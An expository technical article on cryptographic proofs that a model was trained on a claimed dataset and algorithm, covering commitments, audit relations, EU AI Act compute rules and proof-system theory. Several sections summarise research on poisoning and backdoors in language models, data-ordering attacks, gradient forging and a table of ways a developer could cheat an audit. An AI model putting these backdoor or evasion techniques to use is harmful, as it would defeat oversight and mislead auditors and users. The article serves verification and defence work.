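# Cryptographic proof that a model came from a claimed dataset and training algorithm, and what it must cost

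## What is to be proved, and what "overhead" means

A proof of training is a cryptographic protocol that lets the developer of a machine-learning model convince an outsider that the model came from running a stated algorithm on a stated dataset. The outsider does not repeat the training and, in the stricter versions, sees neither the data nor the model. Researchers have built such protocols for small models and for single fine-tuning steps of larger ones, but not for the largest training runs, because making the proof still takes far more computation than the training it covers. How far that computation can be reduced depends partly on mathematics and partly on the definition of "overhead", which people in this field use for several different quantities.

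### The training run

A neural network consists of a large table of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training usually begins with random weights w_0 and repeats one step many times over. In step t the developer's machines take a batch of data, run the network on it (the forward pass) and compute a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. They then work backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each weight moved a little (the backward pass). The list of those slopes is the gradient, g_t. An optimizer, which is a short update rule, combines the gradient with the old weights to give new ones:

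w_{t+1} = Opt(w_t, g_t, η_t, s_t)

Here η_t is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and s_t is a running summary of earlier gradients. The simplest optimizer subtracts η_t · g_t from w_t. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on auditing language models, writes both pretraining and fine-tuning in this form. After T steps the developer has the final weights w_T, which contain no reliable record of the batches used or the number of steps.

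Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The training compute for a model with P weights trained on D tokens is therefore C ≈ 6·P·D. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers (2025) use this formula to estimate 7.5 × 10^22 operations for a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

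### Why an outsider would want proof

The Commission needs such figures because the European Union's AI Act attaches duties to them. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The Commission may also designate a model that the developer has not reported, but only if it learns of the model some other way.

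The outcome then depends on the developer's own calculation. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts any estimation method if the result is accurate to within 30% in the developer's "best judgement". Besides using the formula above, a developer may multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of a chip and the average utilization, all of which come from internal records. A developer could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.2 × 10^25.

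The Commission can look further. Its AI Office began enforcing these rules in August 2026 and that month sent its first formal requests for information. Recipients included more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can demand its weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. This gives them access to the finished model. Testing its weights is a good way to learn how it behaves, but not how many operations went into training it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, conclude that no technical tool currently exists for checking what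 developers report about their training runs.

A proof of training would help because it establishes the dataset and the algorithm, which determine the amount of compute. It would not settle the legal question alone, because the Act's total is cumulative and, under the guidelines, includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer threw away.

The obvious alternative is to rerun the training and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers together. The results also wouldn't match exactly, because small hardware-level differences mean that no two runs end in exactly the same weights. They also consider a harder case than a regulator checking a company, in which states do not trust each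 other's claims about military AI.

### Prover, verifier and commitment

Choi and colleagues call the two parties the prover and the verifier, the standard names in cryptography. The prover trained the model and must convince the verifier, an auditor with far less computing power than training took. A protocol has to work even if the prover lies.

The prover must first make a commitment, so that it cannot change its claim later. A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) requires a commitment to be binding, so that the prover cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data.

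The usual construction for large datasets is the Merkle tree. Take four records, d1 to d4, and a hash function H, which turns any input into a string of 32 bytes in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover computes

    h1 = H(d1)     h2 = H(d2)     h3 = H(d3)     h4 = H(d4)
    h12 = H(h1, h2)               h34 = H(h3, h4)
    root = H(h12, h34)

and publishes only the root. Suppose the verifier later asks to see the third record. The prover sends d3 along with two helper values, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes d3 to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and checks that the result equals the published root. If the prover had sent some other record in place of d3, the results could match only if two different inputs had given the same hash somewhere on the way up, and H makes that infeasible to arrange.

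Doubling the number of records adds only one helper value to an opening, so a dataset of about a trillion records (2^40) needs 40 of them, or 1,280 bytes. Building the tree takes far more work because the prover must hash every record and then combine the hashes in pairs up to the root. That takes seven hashes for four records and roughly two trillion for a trillion records. A plain Merkle tree also doesn't fully hide the records. Anyone who can guess d4 can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with h4, so a careful prover mixes a random number into each record before hashing it.

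The same method works for weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer publish, before training starts, a single hash combining the model's architecture, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights. This hash fixes all three but doesn't show that the developer used them.

### What makes a proof a proof

To close that gap, the prover has to show that the committed ingredients produce the committed result. The exact statement takes some care to write, but it is roughly "this model is the output of this algorithm on this dataset". The prover's evidence is the witness, which consists of all the values the proof has to account for: data, weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate results inside the network).

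A proof system should be complete, so that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds, and sound, so that the verifier accepts a false statement only with a small, stated probability. Designers commonly aim for a probability of about one in 2^100. Choi and colleagues instead use tests that catch large deviations with high probability, and they concede that a few swapped data points would go undetected. *ZKBoost (2026)*, a protocol for models built from decision trees, requires the stronger property of knowledge soundness, under which a prover who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the model.

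A proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Developers want this property because their data and weights are trade secrets. Balan and colleagues see this as the main tension between regulators, who demand openness, and companies, which resist it. Zero knowledge is unnecessary if the developer trusts the auditor with the files, as Choi and colleagues assume.

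A succinct argument is a proof much shorter, and much faster to check, than the computation behind it. Cryptographers say "argument" instead of "proof" when soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Any scheme built on a Merkle tree is an argument, because a prover with unlimited power could find two inputs with the same hash and use them to cheat.

### Five costs

Training takes an amount of work C, with or without an audit, and the prover does extra work E. The multiplicative overhead is (C + E)/C, and the additive overhead is E. Other overheads are the verifier's running time, the length of the proof, and the storage the prover needs to answer questions about a step that finished weeks ago.

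These overheads can differ greatly within a single system. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the existing provers and sums them up: "Verification is cheap; proving is the bottleneck." One system in the review proves a step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on while the large model stays fixed, for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof takes two to four minutes on a data-center chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A verifier can check proofs from another fine-tuning system in under 200 milliseconds. A third system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes.

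Part of the thousandfold gap comes from arithmetic. AI chips are fast at low-precision floating-point arithmetic, whereas these proofs use finite fields, such as the integers modulo a large prime, where one multiplication can take many machine instructions. The other large contributor is the size of the witness. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The prover must then commit to much of this data.

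The storage required depends on how far back the verifier may ask to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one snapshot of a 405-billion-weight model at about 810 gigabytes, so the last hundred steps take up 81 terabytes, which a large cluster can easily spare. Storing every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes. If the verifier may sample from the whole run, the developer must either keep every snapshot or save occasional checkpoints and replay the steps between them.

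To interpret a published overhead figure, we need to know which of these costs it includes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2–10% for their design, compared with an earlier estimate of about 5 × 10^5 for conventional proofs. Their percentage covers what the developer does during training: forcing the chips to compute reproducibly, hashing intermediate values, and storing weights. They count the work of producing proofs at the auditor's request separately, which is defensible but makes their figure narrower in scope than the earlier one.

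### Three readings of "polylogarithmic overhead"

A quantity is polylogarithmic in C, written polylog(C), if some fixed power of log C bounds it. Logarithms grow very slowly. For C = 10^25 the base-2 logarithm is about 83, and even its cube is below 600,000. An author who promises "polylogarithmic overhead" has therefore promised something impressive, but it could be any of these:

- The verifier runs in time polylog(C). For the largest training runs that is well under a second on a phone.
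- The prover runs in time C · polylog(C). Proving costs more than training by a factor that creeps upwards as runs grow.
- The prover's extra work is only polylog(C), on top of the C operations of training.

Polylogarithmic verification and C · polylog(C) proving are established theorems for general computation, so they only need explaining. The hard question is whether polylog(C) extra work could ever be enough. This looks unlikely at first, because 83 squared is about 6,900 operations, which a prover would use up hashing the first few records of the dataset.

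An intermediate goal is sublinear additive overhead, which means that E grows more slowly than C, so E/C tends to zero as runs get larger. Extra work of C^(5/6), an exponent that theorems on matrix multiplication suggest, meets this definition. A fixed 2% overhead does not, because E/C stays at 0.02 however large the run is.

For example, a training run at the EU threshold, C = 10^25 operations, would take about 14 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. This assumes each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilization.

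| Overhead | Extra operations for the prover | Extra time on the same cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1,000 | 10^28 | 39 years |
| Factor of log C ≈ 83 | 8.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 years |
| Factor of 2 | 10^25 | 14 days |
| Additive, C^(5/6) | 6.8 × 10^20 | 84 seconds |

The times underestimate how long proving takes, because they are calculated as if a proof operation ran as fast as a training operation. Xia and colleagues note that, until very recently, provers did not use the circuits that make AI chips fast.

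The second row depends heavily on the power of the logarithm. If log C is squared, the factor is about 6,900 and the proof takes some 270 years. At this size, a polylogarithmic factor can therefore be worse than a constant factor of a thousand, even though log C barely changes as the run grows. In the last row, ten times more training requires only 6.8 times as much extra work, so the extra work falls from 0.0068% of training to 0.0046%.

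It also assumes that the constant in front of C^(5/6) is 1, but asymptotic theorems don't specify that constant. At the EU threshold, a constant of 1,000 would add nearly 7% to the compute used for training. With a constant of about 14,700, the extra compute would equal the training compute, and a sublinear method would need as much in total as one with a fixed overhead factor of 2.

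## What a proof of training has to certify

The computation a proof requires depends on the statement it proves. The statement "this model is the output of this algorithm on this dataset" is too vague because it doesn't specify the initial weights, the order of the data or how the chips rounded their sums. A dishonest developer can exploit each of these gaps. Closing them adds to the witness, and some additions require far more computation than others.

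### The relation

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues reduce the problem to proving that the model equals the output of a public learning algorithm on some data and randomness. The prover commits to the data and randomness, and the verifier should accept only the model that the algorithm produces from them.

Writing out the algorithm gives the full statement. Let X be the dataset, B_t the batch for step t, and r the seed, a single number from which a generator derives every "random" choice in the run. The verifier knows the Merkle roots of the dataset, the initial weights and the final weights (root_X, root_0 and root_T). It also knows the recipe: the architecture A, the loss function L, the optimizer Opt, the learning rates η_0 to η_{T−1}, the number format F and the number of steps T. The prover must have values that satisfy all of these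 lines:

    (1)  root_X is the Merkle root of X
    (2)  r = H(root_X, v)
    (3)  w_0 = Init(A, r), with Merkle root root_0;  s_0 = 0
    (4)  B_0, …, B_{T−1} = Order(X, r)
    (5)  for every t from 0 to T−1, in number format F:
             g_t = Grad(A, L, w_t, B_t, r)
             w_{t+1}, s_{t+1} = Opt(w_t, g_t, η_t, s_t)
    (6)  root_T is the Merkle root of w_T

In line 2, v is a random number that the verifier sends after receiving root_X. In line 5, the optimizer returns the new summary of past gradients, s_{t+1}, along with the new weights. The seed appears there because training often switches off random parts of the network.

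Cryptographers call such a list a relation. In the standard definition, which Liang and colleagues also use, a relation is a set of pairs, each consisting of a public statement and a witness. A statement is true if it has at least one witness. Any training history that leads to the final weights therefore makes the statement true, even if that training never took place.

Choi and colleagues require proof of the training that actually happened. Their Proof-of-Training-Data must be complete despite some hardware noise, and it must be sound in a stricter sense. If a prover with feasible computing power reports any dataset other than the true one for the same final weights, the verifier must reject with high probability, whatever false records the prover constructs. In the simplest false record, training starts at the final weights and takes no steps. Without lines 2 and 3, that record would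 satisfy the relation for any dataset.

### The dataset

A developer can lie about data by training on undeclared records or declaring records it doesn't use. Choi and colleagues point out that undeclared data could add capabilities, install hidden behavior or include forbidden material. Leaving out declared data lets the developer take credit for safety examples the model never saw. Lines 1 and 4 exclude both kinds of lie, since every batch comes from the committed dataset by a fixed rule.

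Tolerating small discrepancies would take much less computation, and it would do little harm if the proof were used only to estimate training compute. It is risky if the proof is meant to rule out hidden behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, while 100 were too few. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

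The backdoor in these experiments only made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. If it does, a random sample of fixed size becomes less likely to include a malicious document as datasets grow. The malicious documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and if the clean ones were about as long, the largest dataset held about 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 malicious ones. With ten times as much data, the chance would be 0.16%. A proof that covers every batch would rule out undeclared additions of any size, but the computation it requires grows with the size of the training run.

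Covering every batch also makes it possible to prove that a record was not used. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) want outsiders to be able to ask whether a given record was used in training or left out. To show that a record is present, the developer opens the Merkle tree at that record. To show that it is absent, the developer can sort the records by hash before building the tree, prove that they are in order, and open the two adjacent records between which the missing one would fall. This establishes what is in the dataset but doesn't rule out an extra training step on other data, which is why Liu and Sharma want a log that accounts for every update.

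### Starting weights, order and seed

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) found that an attacker who changes only the order of the training data can stop a model from learning or teach it behavior of the attacker's choosing, including backdoors. A single pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker was enough to slow learning or undo earlier progress. Without line 4 of the relation, a developer could sabotage a model trained on an unobjectionable dataset and still get a valid certificate.

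A trainer can also cheat through the starting weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a trainer could plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that training uses, while keeping to the agreed dataset and algorithm. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and the data. Whoever holds a secret key can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input very slightly.

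It is uncertain how much of this still holds. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of an October 2025 talk, Aaronson reports that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa found "technical issues" with the paper and that the matter needs more work. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) explains one problem, which it credits to Christ and Gunn. In one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

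Bogdanov and colleagues then prove a new, similar result. The trainer again tampers only with randomness, this time in the first layer of a deep network, and can then find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. Nobody without the secret can do this efficiently. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a slight chance of telling the tampered model from an honest one. The theorem requires the first layer to stay random throughout training and limits how much later layers may stretch or shrink distances.

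The 2022 constructions also need networks of a special form, and UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda, lists a more general method as an open problem. None of these results covers the training of an ordinary language model. Certifying the randomness is still worthwhile because it takes little compute. The generator produces each initial weight only once, whereas training updates it at every step.

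Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure that the randomness used in training is sound. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them jointly. Garg and colleagues note that their protocol works with randomness from the verifier. Choi and colleagues' method needs no message from the verifier. The developer hashes every record, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. Changing a single bit of the data changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the training data.

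The free 32-bit number is meant to let developers repeat a run with different seeds, but it also lets them search about 4.3 billion seeds for one they like. They can get more seeds by changing an insignificant character in the data. Line 2 of the relation prevents this search by mixing in the verifier's number v, provided the verifier notices when a developer keeps submitting new commitments.

Two common kinds of training don't fit this scheme neatly. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so line 3 cannot apply. Instead, root_0 has to match the final root in a proof of the earlier training. Otherwise, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from data generated during the run. Choi and colleagues exclude it because nobody can commit to such data in advance. A proof would also have to cover how the data were generated, including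 every attempt the model made and the score it received, which enlarges the witness.

### The recipe and the arithmetic

The remaining items are easy to state, and leaving any of them open invites a specific kind of cheating.

| Item left open | What a dishonest developer could do |
|---|---|
| Architecture, A | Use the certified weights in a different network, where they compute something else |
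| Loss function, L | Reverse its sign for some records, so that the model learns to do the opposite |
| Learning rates, η_t | Set the rate close to zero while the safety data pass through |
| Optimizer state, s_t | Insert invented "past gradients" that push the weights in a chosen direction |
| Links between steps | Join the end of a hidden run to the start of a declared one |
| Number of steps, T | Train for longer than declared and report less compute |

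Choi and colleagues note a loophole in their own method, which is that temporarily lowering the learning rate could mask the effect of undeclared data. They also describe "gluing", in which a developer joins two runs and never reports secret data that the final model may have trained on before the joint. Line 5 excludes gluing by requiring each step to begin with the exact weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced. Liu and Sharma build the same requirement into their log. They record the weights and optimizer state before and after each update, and the verifier starts with both w_0 and s_0.

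The number format needs care because computers round after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On graphics chips, the order depends partly on quick speed tests run just before a computation, so the same chip can give slightly different results from one run to the next.

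*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) repeated training steps with this tuning switched off. On the same type of chip, the discrepancy disappeared entirely. Between different types, the weights of a small image classifier still differed by about 10^−6. A relation that requires exact equality therefore has to specify the order of operations as well as the number of digits. The developer must train in that order or prove a slightly different computation from the one its chips performed.

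### Different data, same weights

An auditor cannot avoid most of this by studying the final weights, however closely, and a model with a single weight shows why. The model predicts w·x for an input x, and its loss on a record (x, y) is half the squared error, so the gradient is (w·x − y)·x. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

Either of the records (1, 6) and (2, 3) gives a gradient of −6 and moves the weight to 0.6. In the next step, either (1, 6) or (2, 3.9) gives −5.4 and moves the weight to 1.14. A developer who trained twice on (1, 6) can therefore claim to have trained on (2, 3) and then (2, 3.9). Both histories end at 1.14 and satisfy line 5, so a proof of line 5 alone would confirm either one.

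In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call two datasets forgeable if they can produce the same updates in this way, up to a small error. They demonstrated approximate forgeries for standard networks, which are possible because the gradient is averaged over a batch and different batches can have almost the same average. They wanted to know how a company can prove that it has removed a person's data from a model. They concluded that nobody can establish this from the weights, or even from a record of how the weights changed. The only auditable claim a developer can make is about the procedure it followed.

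The forger in the one-weight example had to know that the weight stood at 0.6 before choosing the record (2, 3.9). *zkUnlearner* (2025), a proposal for proving that data have been removed, traces forging to the trainer's control over which records go into which batch. With 1,000 records, a forger can choose among about 2.6 × 10^23 different batches of ten. Lines 2 to 4 remove that control. The false dataset has its own root, and so its own seed and starting weights. If that seed put the starting weight at 0.1 instead of 0, the record (2, 3) would give a gradient of −5.6 and move the weight to 0.66 instead of the 0.6 the forger needed.

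Later work has questioned how good forgeries can be when the developer does control the batches. A forger must pass off the remaining error as hardware noise, so Suliman and colleagues measured both. When they honestly repeated a training step in 32-bit arithmetic, the resulting weights of their small networks differed by at most about 10^−6. Existing attacks that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large, which an auditor would notice immediately. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, the errors were about 100 times as large as the noise. When the forger replaced only one record in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise.

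A stricter auditor could refuse to accept any error. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and co-authors argue for this and have proved that the existing attacks can never achieve an exact match. Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the auditor lacks the original hardware, but they too doubt that exact forgery is practical. The forger must solve one equation per weight, which means billions at once for a large network. Even where infinitely many solutions exist, the forger needs one made of valid records, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a theoretical study of forging, also cites a demonstration that exact forging is unrealistic in fixed-point arithmetic, where numbers have a set number of digits after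 the point.

Exact arithmetic therefore makes a proof considerably more convincing, because the known forgeries all depend on some tolerance for error. The commitment before training is still necessary, because the infeasibility of exact forgery is a conjecture and the false record that starts at the final weights and takes no steps contains no error.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

A flawless proof of all six lines shows the verifier that the committed data produced the committed weights, but the verifier may still know very little about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data". For example, a Merkle root alone doesn't reveal whether the committed file contains medical textbooks or stolen patient records.

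Auditors can test some descriptions of a dataset by computing on its records. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage system called ZkAudit. The developer first proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors can later request the value of any function they choose. For instance, they could have the developer count the records in Spanish or search for a particular text. But no computation on the records alone can show that a license is genuine or that a person rather than another model wrote a text.

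An ordinary proof of training also would not reveal whether the dataset overlaps with someone else's records. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, considers a bank that suspects a company of training on its customer records. The bank commits to a list of authorized records before training, and the auditor checks each training record against that list without seeing its contents. The protocol uses one kind of commitment to prove the training and another to compare the records, but it does not yet ensure that both contain the same data. A dishonest company could therefore train on one dataset and submit another for comparison.

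A proof also covers only the run the developer chose to prove. A company could certify a model that stays below the EU threshold while training a much larger one elsewhere. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* treats ruling out other large training runs as a separate problem, and proposes checking for a property that ordinary use of finished models has and frontier training necessarily lacks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting independent evidence by tapping a datacenter's network connections. Both approaches examine what the chips are doing, because a developer is unlikely to supply a proof for a run it wants to hide.

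The certified model may not be the one that customers use. Linking the two requires a proof that a given output came from the committed weights, which Xia and colleagues class as verifiable inference. The auditor would need such proofs for every answer, or at least a random sample, for as long as the service runs.

Finally, a model can be dangerous even if its training process is perfectly documented. If the committed dataset includes the 250 malicious documents, the developer can truthfully prove every line of the relation and the model will still have the backdoor. The developer may not know about it, because the documents could have come from a stranger's website. Certificates about the finished model's performance can also miss a behavior that appears only after a secret trigger. The proof of training does make the documents traceable. If someone discovers the trigger years later, an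 auditor with access to the committed dataset can search it for the phrase, and the developer cannot claim to have trained on something else.

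## Theorems on general computation: cheap checking, and a prover slower by a constant factor

Checking the six lines of the relation is a computation that hashes the dataset, derives the seed, runs T steps and hashes the result. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to prove that any such computation was done correctly. In Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol, the prover and verifier exchange a few messages. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, removed the exchange, so that every computation has a short certificate that anyone can check. Most later theorems reduce the prover's work.

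### The run as a table of equations

The prover first breaks the computation into very simple equations. Take the one-weight model from the forging example again, but with a learning rate of 1 to keep the numbers whole. Each training step then needs four equations:

    p = w · x            (prediction)
    e = p − y            (error)
    g = e · x            (gradient)
    w_new = w − g        (update)

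Three steps from a starting weight of 5 fill this table:

| Step | w | x | y | p | e | g | w_new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

The table is the witness. It is valid if every row satisfies the four equations and each w_new equals the w of the next row.

Suppose a dishonest prover writes p = 4 in step 2 and computes everything afterwards correctly. Only one equation in the table is false, but step 2 now ends with a weight of 0, and step 3 ends with a weight of 12 instead of 4. In a run with a trillion equations, a verifier who checked a random thousand would almost certainly miss the false one.

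### How an encoding spreads the error

The prover therefore commits to a redundant encoding of the table. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101. For each column, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 takes the column's three values at z = 1, 2 and 3. The polynomials for three of the columns are p(z), w(z) and x(z), and the prover evaluates them at all 101 points.

If the predictions are right, p(z) − w(z)·x(z) is zero at z = 1, 2 and 3. It is then a multiple of (z−1)(z−2)(z−3), and the prover can find a polynomial q(z) of degree at most 1 such that

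    p(z) − w(z)·x(z) = q(z)·(z−1)(z−2)(z−3)

With the false prediction in step 2, the left side equals 1 at z = 2, and the right side equals 0 there whatever q is. The two sides are therefore different polynomials of degree at most 4, so they agree at no more than four points. Checking a random point catches the false prediction with probability at least 97/101, or about 96%. For a million steps and a prime near 2^64, the chance of missing a single false prediction is below one in nine trillion.

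The verifier handles the other equations in the same way, including the link between rows, which becomes w_new(z) = w(z+1). The procedure has four steps:

1. The prover puts the encoded columns and q into Merkle trees and sends the roots.
2. The verifier picks random points.
3. The prover opens the trees at those points.
4. The verifier checks the equations there.

The order matters, because a prover who knew the points in advance could make the equations hold only at those points. The verifier must also test that the committed lists come from low-degree polynomials. Otherwise, the prover could choose a convenient value of p separately at each point.

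Kilian's original version used a more elaborate encoding, called a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), but the same commit-and-open procedure. Micali's certificate replaces the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function applied to the roots. The security proof treats the hash as a random oracle, an idealized function with perfectly random outputs, which real hash functions only approximate. Athamnah, Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2025), in *Linear Prover IOPs in Log Star Rounds*, note that replacing the verifier with a hash is not sound for every protocol, and that researchers have found attacks on some practical ones.

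The verifier does little work. Suppose the encoding of a run at the EU threshold has 2^90 entries, and each check reads three of them and has a one-in-two chance of catching a cheating prover. After a hundred checks, the chance that a cheating prover escapes detection is one in 2^100. Those checks need 300 openings of 90 hashes each, or about 860 kilobytes. Ten times as much training adds three or four hashes per opening. The verifier must also know which equations apply, but that takes little effort when the same few equations repeat at every step.

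Kilian's prover, however, had a large polynomial overhead, according to Holmgren and Rothblum's *Faster Sounder Succinct Arguments and IOPs* (2022). If proving took even C^2 operations, proving a run of 10^25 operations would take 10^50. The 2016 paper *Interactive Oracle Proofs* let the prover send several long encoded messages instead of one, with the verifier reading only a few places in each. It obtained a quasilinear prover, whose work is C times a power of log C. Part of this logarithmic factor comes from the encoding, since the fastest standard method for evaluating a polynomial at n points takes about n·log n steps.

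### Layer by layer, without committing to the middle

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced a different approach, now known as the GKR protocol. It treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two values, arranged in layers from the input to the output. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024), a set of lecture notes, first describes a protocol that fails. The verifier asks the prover for the two values that feed the output gate, picks one at random, asks for the two that feed it, and so on down to the input. If the prover lies about one gate near the input of a circuit with d layers, the verifier catches the lie with probability only about 1/2^d.

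GKR encodes each layer as a polynomial, so that a single wrong gate changes the polynomial almost everywhere. Let V_i(z) be the polynomial for layer i, counting from the output, where z is a gate's label. Each layer depends on the one below it:

    V_i(z) = Σ over a, b of  add_i(z,a,b)·(V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)) + mult_i(z,a,b)·V_{i+1}(a)·V_{i+1}(b)

The polynomial add_i equals 1 when gate z adds the outputs of gates a and b, and 0 otherwise; mult_i does the same for multiplication. The prover's claim about one point of layer i is therefore a claim about a very large sum over layer i+1.

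Sum-check shrinks this claim one variable at a time. For example, f(a,b) = 2a + 3ab + b sums to 9 over the four inputs where a and b are each 0 or 1. The prover sums f over b alone and sends the result, s(a) = 7a + 1, and the verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 9. The verifier then picks a random value for a, say 5, and the prover must now show that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = s(5) = 36. After one more round with b = 7, the verifier only needs to confirm that f(5,7) = 122. A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a wrong line, such as 8a + 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so at a random a the wrong line almost certainly gives a wrong value, and the prover is left with another false claim to prove.

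In GKR, the sum-check ends with claims about two random points of layer i+1. Another step combines them into a claim about one point, and the procedure moves down a layer. When it reaches the input, the verifier computes the last value itself. The prover never commits to the intermediate values, which in training would include all the activations and gradients.

In the theorem Jin presents, the verifier runs in time n·poly(d, log S) for a circuit with n inputs, S gates and d layers. The prover's time is polynomial in S, and the soundness error is 1/100. Because the verifier's time depends on depth, the protocol is of limited use for training. A million steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through 100 network layers, make a circuit at least 200 million layers deep. The protocol is better suited to proving a single step, with commitments linking each step to the next.

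Later work made its prover much faster. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) reports that a naive prover takes at least on the order of S^3 steps and that Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler had reduced this to S·log S. Thaler removed the logarithm for circuits with regular wiring. In experiments, the new prover was about 200 times as fast as the earlier one and less than 10 times slower than a C++ program that only evaluated the same circuit. For matrix multiplication alone, Thaler's proof adds work of lower order than the multiplication itself.

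### A constant factor when every bit counts

These results count an addition or multiplication in a large finite field as one operation. The field has to be large because the soundness error, the chance of accepting a false claim, is roughly one over its size. But replacing each bit of a bitwise computation with a large field element multiplies the prover's work by a factor that grows with the computation. *Proving as Fast as Computing* (Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, 2021) avoids this for Boolean circuits, in which each gate takes a limited number of bits and outputs one bit. If the original circuit has S gates, the prover is a circuit with O(S) gates, meaning at most a fixed multiple of S. The soundness error is a constant that the designer can make as small as desired.

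The obstacle was the encoding. In the table example, the verifier could check p = w·x because the product of two polynomials is again a polynomial. Other error-correcting codes take only linear time to compute, but none of those known has this property. Athamnah and colleagues found a simple way round the problem. They run a sum-check in which the problem halves each round while the field grows. In round i, the problem has size n/2^i and the field about 2^i elements, so each field operation costs some power i^c of bit operations. The total work is

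    n/2 · 1^c + n/4 · 2^c + n/8 · 3^c + …

which adds up to a constant times n. The chance of missing a lie falls by half each round, so its total also stays bounded. The fast code comes in only at the end. A further refinement makes the problem shrink ever faster and cuts the number of rounds from log S to about log* S, the number of times one must take the logarithm of S to get down to 1. That is at most 5 for any computation anyone will ever run. Fewer rounds help on graphics chips, which have to finish one round before starting the next.

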